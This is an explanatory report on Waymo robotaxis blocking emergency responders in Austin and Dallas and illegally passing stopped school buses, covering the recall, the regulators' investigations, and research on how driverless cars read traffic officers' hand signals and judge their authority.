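Waymo was expanding by then, and the best-known recent cases were in Texas. A battalion chief told city council committees that in October 2025 a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over an empty hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. The Austin Chronicle covered the meeting, which was mainly about a mass shooting in spring 2026.

At 1:58 a.m. on March 1, 2026, Austin received the first emergency call about a gunman who killed three people and injured 15 at a bar on West Sixth Street. About eight minutes later, a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. The car was on its way to pick up a nearby rider, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that the car had "identified a road blockage"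 and begun a U-turn, and that it yielded when an ambulance appeared partway through the turn.

A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker, got in and drove it into a parking garage. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that this took about a minute and a half from the officer's arrival, so the car blocked the street for somewhat longer. The ambulance took another route. The ambulance service confirmed that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance" but said this had no significant effect on patient care or the overall response.

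The video of that car spread widely, but another obstruction minutes later may have been worse. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five Waymo cars lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders reached Waymo's remote assistance. Officials said that patient care did not suffer, but they were talking about the car on Nueces Street. The effect of the Waymo queue on patients is less clear.

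The city had expected Waymo to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from the scene with a geofence, a boundary on the map that the cars won't cross. According to the ambulance commander, the actual zone was much smaller. Waymo didn't attend the council meeting but said it had already given city and state officials a confidential account of the night, including what it had learned and what it planned to improve.

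The Dallas case followed a gas explosion and fire on May 28, 2026, that killed three people at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff district. Body camera video shows an empty Waymo car sitting sideways in a nearby street, and a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, telling it to go forward and reaching in to grab the steering wheel. He got through to a remote employee, who said after more than 30 seconds that the system seemed to have a problem. When Banda offered to drive the car himself, the employee first asked for his agency and badge number. Banda then drove the car out of the way. The exchange took about three and a half minutes, according to KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026).

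Waymo said the car was making a three-point turn to leave, as other cars were doing, and was yielding to passing traffic when the officer approached. It also said the street "remained clear" and other vehicles got by. The two accounts may be compatible, because FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the car as partially blocking the route, and a gap wide enough for a car can be too narrow for a fire engine. Banda said he could hear sirens and another engine was coming down the street by the time he had control.

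By Waymo's account, both cars sensibly began turning round to leave an emergency, but each yielded halfway through the turn, when it was across the road. Waymo's Jaguars are roughly 4.7 metres long and 2 metres wide. On a street with 7 metres between the parked cars, a Jaguar that stops parallel to the kerb leaves about 5 metres, which is plenty for a fire engine. One that stops sideways leaves at most 2.3 metres, which is too little. A rule to stop and yield can therefore work at the start of a turn but block the road five seconds later. The car would do better to finish the turn, or not to start it when sirens are approaching.

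Officers cleared the Texas cars faster than San Francisco crews cleared many driverless cars in 2023, mainly because Waymo now lets responders drive its vehicles. Training may also matter, though two incidents aren't enough to tell. Austin had trained its responders to deal with driverless cars, while Dallas was still working out its procedures in March. State rules requiring operators to file a plan for responders were not due until the end of May.

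Driverless cars still get in the way, even though they recover faster. In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, San Francisco's fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, says that Waymo's cars are again frequently blocking fire stations and that "Their default is to freeze." *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) explains that crews there first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, then wait to see whether staff can move it remotely, and only then may get control themselves. Each step takes time. When a power cut stranded many cars in December 2025, one of them held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

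### How Tesla's crashes differ

Tesla's Autopilot has a worse record of hitting emergency vehicles, but for a different reason. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, and the driver must keep watching the road. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation after 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had struck vehicles at emergency scenes. By June 2022, it had counted 16 such crashes. Most of the original 11 happened after dark, at scenes with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

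To avoid these crashes, a Tesla only had to brake for a physical hazard, the large vehicle standing in front of it, without understanding the signs that the scene was closed. Driver-assistance systems of that period often gave little weight to stationary objects, because braking for every overhead sign or parked car would have made them unusable. This may explain some of the crashes. By contrast, most of the robotaxis in San Francisco's reports stopped short of the fire engine. On April 18, 2023, a Cruise car stopped about ten feet behind an engine at a working fire and stayed there for ten minutes.

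NHTSA's investigation eventually focused on the human drivers. In crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, yet most drivers did nothing to avoid it. Autopilot typically gave up control less than a second before the crash. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the prompts for drivers to pay attention. The agency closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software were still crashing.

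## Why did robotaxis pass stopped school buses?

At least two different errors led Waymo's robotaxis to pass stopped school buses. In autumn 2025, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. In January 2026, a remote employee wrongly told a waiting car that the bus in front of it had its signals off. Waymo has explained the first error in a recall report, but the causes of most later incidents are not public.

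### Why the law is so strict

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In Texas, traffic in both directions must wait.

Cars must stop for a stopped school bus even when the road looks empty, partly because the bus can hide a whole group of children. In January 2026, a robotaxi passed a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin, where the speed limit is 35 mph. At that speed, a car covers nearly 16 metres a second and needs about 17 metres to stop on a dry road, even if the brakes come on instantly. A child who runs out from in front of the bus can reach the middle of the next lane in under a second.

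A driverless car may brake sooner than a person would, but it can't see through a bus either. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, ran towards her school from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit her. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Her injuries were minor (Education Week, 2026). No bus was involved, but a car would have just as little warning if a child stepped out from behind one.

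The rule also lets children rely on cars to stop. A seven-year-old who has learned that cars stop for the bus may not look before crossing. If drivers stopped only when they thought someone was about to cross, children would have to guess whether each driver would stop, and young children are bad at that.

### Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a school bus in Atlanta, Georgia, was letting students off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It had also extended its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. A Waymo car with no safety operator on board approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove past its entire left side. On the way it passed close to the students getting off,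 according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The regulator learned of this from a media report. On October 17 it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, covering an estimated 2,000 cars. It knew of only one incident, but it thought others were highly likely to have occurred because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

In Austin, school bus cameras recorded many cases of robotaxis passing stopped buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put new cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. When the system flags possible violations, staff at the camera company check the footage and pass on the ones they think are real offences. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school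 buses* explains that school district police then decide whether to mail a citation to the car's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo. Because people review each video before a citation goes out, the district's count is much better evidence than a collection of complaints would be.

By November 20, 2025, Austin ISD had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. It had learned of three in the previous two days. One video shows a car driving past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The car then went through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped. The district's lawyers described this in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles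 illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes another car that passed a bus in north Austin while students were crossing.

The count reached 20 by December 1 and 24 by mid-January. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* later reported 25. Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

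In its November letter, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. It believed its latest software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company was more cautious the following May, when it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a construction zone. Stopping for over eight hours a day, including both rush hours, would have cost it far more business in Austin, and some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses. But the district was asking for a temporary pause and had a video of a child in the road.

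### How a courtesy to buses went wrong

On December 10, 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles with its fifth-generation automated driving system (ADS). According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these cars stopped or slowed for a school bus as they should, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

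The cause was a feature that Waymo had added to keep its cars from holding up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. For example, if a robotaxi is blocking a city bus that needs to pull out, the robotaxi should move out of the way. But while a car was waiting for a school bus, the ADS could classify the car as possibly impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the way.

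The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car as impeding a priority vehicle when the car was only waiting for a school bus. Waymo's description doesn't make clear what the new method got wrong. Perhaps it treated a bus stopped in a traffic lane as one trying to pull away. A stopped school bus will eventually drive on, and a 30-second error in predicting when could be enough to cause the mistake.

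The first event that Waymo traced to this problem happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but the regulator says the Atlanta car stopped first, so these may be two different events. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On October 30 the company decided to issue a fix without waiting for its next regular release, and it installed the fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17.

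The December recall put no new software on the road, because Waymo had finished the update more than three weeks before it filed the recall report. Between those dates, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause operations at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days after the email. News reports of violations "after the December recall" are accurate about the dates, but those violations should be judged against the November software update.

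Waymo also told the regulator that no collisions had resulted and that the car's pedestrian-detection sensors "remained fully functional" as it drove past a bus. Working sensors make its cars less dangerous than a distracted driver at the same spot. They help less with the children the law is mainly meant to protect, because those children may be hidden from every sensor until they step into the lane.

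### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how a change in prediction could reverse a car's decision. The numbers are made up for illustration, and Waymo's real planner is certainly more complicated. Suppose the planner adds up the penalties for passing the bus and for waiting, then chooses the option with the lower total.

Passing costs 1 for the risk of a collision. Breaking the stop rule costs another 100, multiplied by the software's confidence that the bus has its signals on, which is 0.9:

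Passing = 1 + 100 × 0.9 = 91

Waiting costs 3 for the delay. Impeding a priority vehicle costs another 100, multiplied by *q*, the probability that the car is in such a vehicle's way:

Waiting = 3 + 100 × *q*

| Chance of impeding (*q*) | Cost of passing | Cost of waiting | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91 | 8 | Waits |
| 0.50 | 91 | 53 | Waits |
| 0.88 | 91 | 91 | Either |
| 0.95 | 91 | 98 | Passes the bus |

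The bus, the children and the car's confidence about the signals are the same in every row. With the old prediction method, *q* might have stayed near 0.05 at school buses, and nobody would have noticed that the planner gave the two rules equal weight. A new method that sometimes puts *q* at 0.95 reveals the mistake in the weights. The new method could be more accurate across all the vehicles a robotaxi meets and still reveal this mistake at school buses.

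Engineers could correct the prediction, so that *q* falls back to 0.05. They could also rank the stop rule above the rule about impeding, so that the planner compares the options on the stop rule first and considers other penalties only to break a tie. Passing then has a stop-rule penalty of 90 and waiting has none, so the car waits even when *q* is 0.95. Raising the penalty for breaking the stop rule from 100 to 1,000 has the same result here, because the total penalty is then 901 for passing and at most 103 for waiting.

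Waymo's fix resembles the ranking. The company wrote that the updated ADS "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying put for a school bus with its signals on. This is more reliable than improving the prediction would be, since it works even when the prediction is wrong. The drawback is that a car that always waits for the bus will also wait when an ambulance is stuck behind the car, but in most such cases the bus driver can end the stop by pulling in the arm or waving the car on.

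However, the ranking only works if the car correctly recognises the bus's signals. If the planner obeyed the stop rule whenever there was the slightest chance that the signals were on, a robotaxi would stop for every parked school bus. In practice, it needs a cut-off, such as 50% confidence. Below the cut-off, the stop rule doesn't apply, however high its rank, and the car can pass the bus.

### Violations that the recall may not explain

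Waymo linked 12 citations to the priority error, all for events between September 25 and November 14. By November 14, Austin alone had 19 violations on video. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven violations there have no public explanation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district's videos start on August 19, so some of the seven may have happened before the new software was widely in use. Atlanta's count goes back to May, three months before the release. Waymo may also have known of incidents that had not yet led to a citation.

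There may have been other problems too. According to the recall report, the November update included other "enhancements to behavior around school buses", which Waymo did not describe. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin ISD, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. Stopping and then going fits the priority error well. Driving past without stopping could have several causes, including a failure to detect the signals.

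Austin ISD complained in a letter that five violations came after November 5, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. If the district's latest video was from November 14, all five happened while Waymo was still installing the software, and the cars involved may not have received it yet. The violations after November 17 are therefore stronger evidence against the update than these five.

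In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a parking lot and some buses for testing. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours with seven district buses from different manufacturers. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after the tests, he told School Transportation News. A test like this can check whether a car recognises the lights and stop arms on different makes of bus. It is less likely to reproduce errors that depend on other drivers ignoring the bus, or on traffic that leads the car to wrongly calculate that it is blocking someone.

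### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

On January 12, 2026, other drivers did ignore a stopped school bus. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street while the westbound bus picked up students on the other side of the road. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

The stopped robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the robotaxi's right. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the robotaxi was one of six vehicles that passed the bus, and the other five were ordinary passenger cars.

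IBTimes' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the robotaxi stopped behind the bus, but the NTSB says it was traveling in the opposite direction. The difference matters a little because a driver facing a bus across several lanes may more easily believe that the stop doesn't apply to him, although it did on this undivided street.

Shepardson's report for Reuters suggests that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events. If Reuters is right, the software may have treated the other drivers' behaviour as evidence that the signals were off. That inference is unreliable at school buses, where many drivers pass illegally, though it often works elsewhere. A line of cars driving through a junction, for example, usually means that the light is green. Some of the Austin videos show human drivers passing buses alongside the robotaxis,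 Education Week reports, but in the worst of the November cases all the other vehicles had stopped and the robotaxi drove on.

This failure was different from the one in the recall. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was trying to get out of the bus's way, and Waymo had already installed the November update on all the affected cars. The robotaxi stopped and waited until a person gave it a false answer. That answer presumably made it less confident that the signals were on, so the stop rule no longer seemed to apply. Ranking the stop rule above every other rule would not have helped.

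It is unknown why the agent said "No", and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. But NHTSA had seen the possible problem almost six weeks earlier. On December 3, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria that the software or remote staff used to decide whether a car could proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance during an incident.

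The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23. It is looking at the Austin incidents as a group, including one on January 14 involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. It later added a March 25 incident in which a Waymo car passed a bus that had stopped for students, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The board cannot order a recall, but it intends to issue safety recommendations.

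### Did the November update work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened RQ26006, a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the remedy. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update.

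That is less damning than it sounds, because the periods before and after the update differ greatly in length. Waymo dates the defect to software that reached most cars in mid-September 2025, about two months before the update was complete. Nearly a year passed between the update and the query. Even if violations had fallen to a quarter of their earlier rate, the later period could contain more of them, despite the summer holidays. NHTSA has not said how the rate changed.

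The update probably reduced violations in Austin, but it clearly didn't stop them. The school district counted 19 in about 12 weeks up to November 14, then five more by mid-January. Allowing for holidays, those five came in about six weeks of school, so the rate fell from roughly 1.5 a week to about 0.8. At the old rate, six weeks would have produced nine violations on average, and there would have been about a 12% chance of five or fewer.

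Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, is unimpressed by this kind of improvement. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (2026), he writes that a "material improvement" is easier to achieve "when you're 10x worse than you need to be". He doesn't say that Waymo's cars actually were ten times worse than they needed to be. Even so, a company can honestly report a large improvement while its cars still break a law that protects children.

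NHTSA's count is hard to reconcile with the public ones. If it included all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 more must have happened after the update, but Austin had reported only about six or seven from that period. NHTSA may know of many incidents that never became public, or it may have left out some of the early ones. Its filing lists only eight traffic citations from Austin and keeps the manufacturer's count and the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the document.

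Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. If so, it has gone without a citation through the end of one school year and the first months of the next, a much better record than in the autumn of 2025. Software changes made after the November update may have fixed the problems that remained. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and the first event that Waymo traced to the priority error did not lead to a citation. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring, and it could show whether the problems are fixed by publishing what the same monitoring has found since March.

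Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. A recall suits a part with one defect and one replacement, but Waymo's cars passed school buses for more than one reason. A report on one of those reasons can be correct and complete while the cars keep passing buses for the others.

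### How often human drivers pass school buses

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Austin ISD's cameras used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year by all drivers, and now record a little over 7,000. The current total is about 13 a year for each bus, or roughly 40 every school day across the city. Waymo's 25 violations are a tiny share of it.

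Waymo's share of the violations has to be compared with its share of the traffic. If 7,000 violations are spread over a school year of about 36 weeks, all drivers together commit about 194 a week. Waymo's cars committed 1.5 a week in autumn 2025, or 0.8% of that total. They were therefore worse than the average Austin driver if they made up less than 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped school buses, and better if they made up more. At the winter rate of 0.8 violations a week, that threshold falls to about 0.4%. Robotaxis spend far more of the day on the road than private cars do, but 0.8% of a large city's traffic is still a lot for one taxi fleet. Waymo's cars were probably worse than average that autumn, but in winter they could have been better or worse.

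Waymo has better data than its recall report contains. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the report doesn't give those figures. In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by encounters would give a failure rate that anyone could compare with a rate for human drivers on the same streets.

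The average human driver is also a low standard for this offence, because the average includes people who were looking at a phone or knowingly broke the law. Fines work well on these people. Only about 1% of drivers who get a $300 ticket in Austin pass a stopped school bus again, according to School Transportation News. Fines don't affect a robotaxi fleet in the same way. Tickets for all 25 of Waymo's violations would have totalled $7,500, and the cars would still drive the same way until engineers found the cause and rewrote the software.

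## Can a driverless car tell whose directions to follow?

Software can recognise standard police signals in clear video, but it is much less reliable at telling whom a signal is for. Researchers have hardly tested whether it can tell who has the authority to give one. People are harder to interpret than school buses, which use much the same lights and stop arms every time. A person in the road may use an official signal, a casual wave or a shout, and may be a police officer, a neighbour or somebody who wants to rob the passenger.

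### From a wave to a decision

Suppose a driverless car is waiting at a red light near a crash. A police officer in the junction waves it through, while a bystander on the corner waves it back. To respond well, the car has to do five things:

1. Notice that both people are signalling, and aren't just stretching or greeting a friend.
2. Read the officer's signal as "go" and the bystander's as "stop" or "go back".
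3. Work out that both signals are for this car and not for the one behind it.
4. Recognise that the officer may direct traffic and the bystander may not.
5. Conclude that the officer's signal overrides the red light, but not the duty to avoid hitting anyone.

Bystanders can't order the car to stay, but this one may have spotted a child or a fire hose that neither the officer nor the car can see. A careful driver would obey the officer but drive slowly and look for whatever was worrying the bystander.

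Behaviour prediction may correctly forecast that the officer will go on standing in the junction without identifying what the officer wants the car to do. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) distinguishes a person's own plans ("self-intention") from what the person wants others to do ("cross-intention").

A mistake at any of the five steps can make the final result wrong. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). This is only a rough guide, because real errors aren't independent. Darkness, for example, makes several steps harder at once. Most published scores cover just one step, reading the signal.

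### How software reads a gesture

One common method of recognizing gestures reduces a person to a stick figure. The software marks keypoints, such as the shoulders, wrists and hips, in each frame of video, then classifies their positions and movements. Another method feeds the images themselves to a neural network, one at a time or in sequence. A stick figure leaves out clothing and background, which makes gestures easier to compare but also removes the uniform that could help identify a police officer.

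Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, applied the stick-figure method to pedestrians. Their software finds 17 keypoints in each frame. People look smaller when they are further away, so it rescales every point:

rescaled position = (position − midpoint of the hips) ÷ torso size

Torso size is the average of four distances between the shoulders and the hips. If a wrist is 120 pixels above the hips and the torso size is 100 pixels, the wrist is 1.2 torso lengths above them, and that figure would be the same if the person stood twice as far away. The software uses these points to calculate 76 features, such as the average height of each hand and how fast it moves. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classifies the movement as "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" or "no gesture".

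The system classified 87% of clips correctly, but only 71% of the stop signals. A raised hand can mean "stop" or "hello", and movement helps to tell them apart. Without movement features, the system recognised only 59% of stop signals. However, the dataset had just 180 clips, and the percentages fit a test set of 54 clips with 17 stop signals, so the improvement was probably only two clips. The researchers also cropped the videos to a single pedestrian and removed the frames before and after each gesture, so the system never had to detect that somebody was signalling.

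Scores for police signals are higher, probably in part because the signals are standardised. In *Interactive Cognition of Self-driving*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) used three synchronised cameras on the front of a vehicle to collect 250,760 images of traffic police gestures in varied light and weather. Their network tracks how the keypoints move over time and combines the three views. It was 96.5% accurate on people imitating police signals.

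In *FDMB-YOLOv11*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signals in single images. Chinese traffic police use eight signals, including "stop", "turn left" and "pull over". An off-the-shelf detection model scored 80% on mean average precision, a measure of how well a system finds and labels objects, but it consistently labelled "turn left" as "turn right". A modified version scored 97% and no longer confused the two.

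The 97% may be too high. Zhang and colleagues took 3,728 frames from a public dataset at ten frames a second and split them individually between training and testing, so nearly identical frames may have ended up in both. They also made their dark and overexposed images by editing brightness, which leaves out headlight glare and flashing blue lights.

Research on police signals also depends on very little footage. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, identifies only one public dataset for recognising them. It consists of 21 videos of people imitating the eight Chinese signals, some of them indoors. The labels start late to give models more time to gather evidence, which, according to the survey, rewards late recognition. *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) lists a second dataset, which contains body poses but no images.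 It also distinguishes recordings of isolated gestures from continuous ones, where software has to find where each gesture begins and ends, as a car in traffic always must.

Vision-language models, which take images and text and can describe a scene in words, might need less specialised training data. Bossen and colleagues tested three that could run without an internet connection. They used eight videos of one actor standing one or two metres from the camera, against a white wall, and split them into eight-frame segments, each about a quarter of a second long. The models had to choose one of nine labels for each segment.

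| Source of the answer | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Captions by human drivers | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.14 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most examples of a signal and rarely reports it when it is absent. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 segments, so it would have scored very well on a test made up only of stop signals. The low human score suggests that a quarter of a second is often too short to show what a gesture means, so the test itself partly explains the low scores. The models are also old as of late 2026, and newer ones may do far better. Bossen and colleagues also filmed a more realistic set, 18 videos of police directing traffic around a bicycle race, but they published it without labels and tested no models on it.

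### Is the signal for this car?

People in the street move their hands all the time, and very few of these movements are signals to a car. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 346 short videos of pedestrians meeting vehicles, taken from a public collection. Only 23 contained an explicit gesture to the vehicle. The researchers gave frames from the videos to OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked about each video in three ways and took the majority answer. The model's answers were wrong or uncertain for 21 of the 23.

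Most of the missed gestures were small and quick, such as a hand raised at waist height while holding a shopping bag. A researcher couldn't find one of the nods even after watching the video repeatedly. GPT-4o was also wrong or unsure about 26 of 46 videos that contained no gesture, usually because somebody was looking at the car or crossing in front of it. Its written explanations included sensible clues, such as where a person was facing, but people also look at cars just to avoid being hit. Tran and colleagues ran the test in January 2025 to study why models make mistakes, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

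An officer at a junction is easier to see, but often signals to several lines of traffic at once. The officer may hold back the nearest lane with one palm while waving a side street through with the other hand. A car that recognizes the wave but applies it to itself will drive into the cross traffic. The actor in Bossen and colleagues' study performed two combined signals of this kind, but the classification test covered only the part meant for the driver facing the actor.

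Human drivers can often resolve doubts about an officer's directions by making eye contact, or by rolling forward slightly and watching the officer's reaction. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026) cites research in which pedestrians expected a driverless car to acknowledge their signals, and preferred a car that answered on an external display. Police and firefighters might benefit even more from such acknowledgement, because an officer who waves at a stationary robotaxi has no obvious way to tell whether the car missed the signal or recognised it and is staying put for another reason.

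### Who may direct traffic?

*Authorized Traffic Controller Hand Gesture Recognition for Situation-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mishra, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the most direct attempt to check authority, a system that first looks for an authorised controller and then reads only that person's hands. It ignores a pedestrian waving to a friend, even if the wave resembles a police signal. The system labelled 96.7% of frames correctly and needed about 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels roughly 10 metres.

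That score measures how well the system reads hands. The researchers demonstrated that it could pick out authorised people only on example pictures from websites, and they give no error rate. In one picture, it correctly accepted a roadside mannequin as a controller, since the mannequin was there to direct highway traffic. But this also shows that the system judges by appearance, so it might accept someone in a convincing costume.

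Appearance is usually a good guide to whose directions a car should follow. Flaggers, the workers who control traffic at roadworks, usually wear bright clothing and carry a sign reading "stop" or "slow". Security guards are harder to judge because they can look much like police but generally have authority only on the property they are guarding. A guard's signal may matter in a shopping centre's car park but have no legal force on the street outside, so the car needs to know where the property ends.

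If a resident ran into the road outside a burning house and held up both hands, almost any driver would stop, even though the resident had no uniform and probably no legal authority. A driverless car that obeyed only people who looked official might drive round the resident, or round a plain-clothes detective. But if the car obeyed everybody, a teenager could send it through a red light for fun.

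Which mistake is worse depends on what the person is asking for. Let *p* be the probability that the car ought to obey, *A* the cost of ignoring somebody it should have obeyed, and *B* the cost of obeying somebody it should have ignored. Obeying is the better choice when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

If the signal is "stop", obeying a prankster wastes a few seconds, while ignoring the resident could put the car among hoses and people. With *B* at 1 and *A* at 20, the car should stop if there is at least a 5% chance that the signal deserves it. If the signal is "drive through the red light", obeying the wrong person could cause a crash, while ignoring a real officer causes a delay. With *B* at 50 and *A* at 5, the car should be about 91% sure before it goes. These values are invented, but a car should generally need much stronger evidence of authority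 to break a traffic rule than to stop.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, recommend software that could support this kind of decision. It would estimate how likely it is to have read the gesture correctly and how likely the person is to have authority, then pass both estimates to the planner. With only a single label such as "officer: stop", the planner could not distinguish uncertainty about the gesture from uncertainty about the person's authority.

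Commercial driverless cars already follow some directions. In 2019, Futurism described a Waymo video in which one of the company's cars obeyed police hand signals at an intersection without working traffic lights. Waymo (2024) later announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had confirmed in closed-course tests that its cars could recognise officers' instructions, but the announcement didn't include a success rate. Waymo's November 2026 recall over hand-directed traffic suggests that its cars didn't follow such directions reliably enough on real streets.

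### What does a signal override?

An officer's wave can override a red light, a one-way sign or a painted lane, but the car still must not hit anyone who steps out in front of it. Engineers can write this ranking into the planner, but doing so makes a false detection of an officer more dangerous. If the software misidentifies a man in a dark jacket as an officer, the red light no longer keeps the car stopped.

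A system that learns from recordings of human drivers may never learn that an officer's directions outrank a traffic light. Bossen and colleagues point out that when an officer waves traffic forward at a green light, the recording doesn't show whether the driver was following the officer or the light. Only scenes in which the two conflict can show that. Mishra and colleagues give the example of an officer who holds up a palm at a green light because there is a large pothole beyond it. Such scenes are rare, so a system could train on recordings of thousands of junctions with an officer present and still learn mainly to follow the lights.

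Directions also expire, usually without anybody saying so. Tandon and colleagues list a 2022 case in which San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that was travelling at night without headlights. The car moved forward when the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. Human drivers know that a traffic stop lasts until the officer ends it, even if the officer goes back to the patrol car. A raised palm at a junction stops applying much sooner, often as soon as the officer turns to face another street.

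With spoken orders, such as the ones police shouted at the robotaxi in Los Angeles, the car also has to work out whom the order is for and whether the speaker has the authority to give it. In addition, it has to match the voice to a person and determine what "left" refers to.

### People who stop cars on purpose

A driverless car should stop for a person in its path whether or not that person has any authority, because hitting someone is nearly always far worse than waiting. This means anyone willing to stand in the road can hold the car there.

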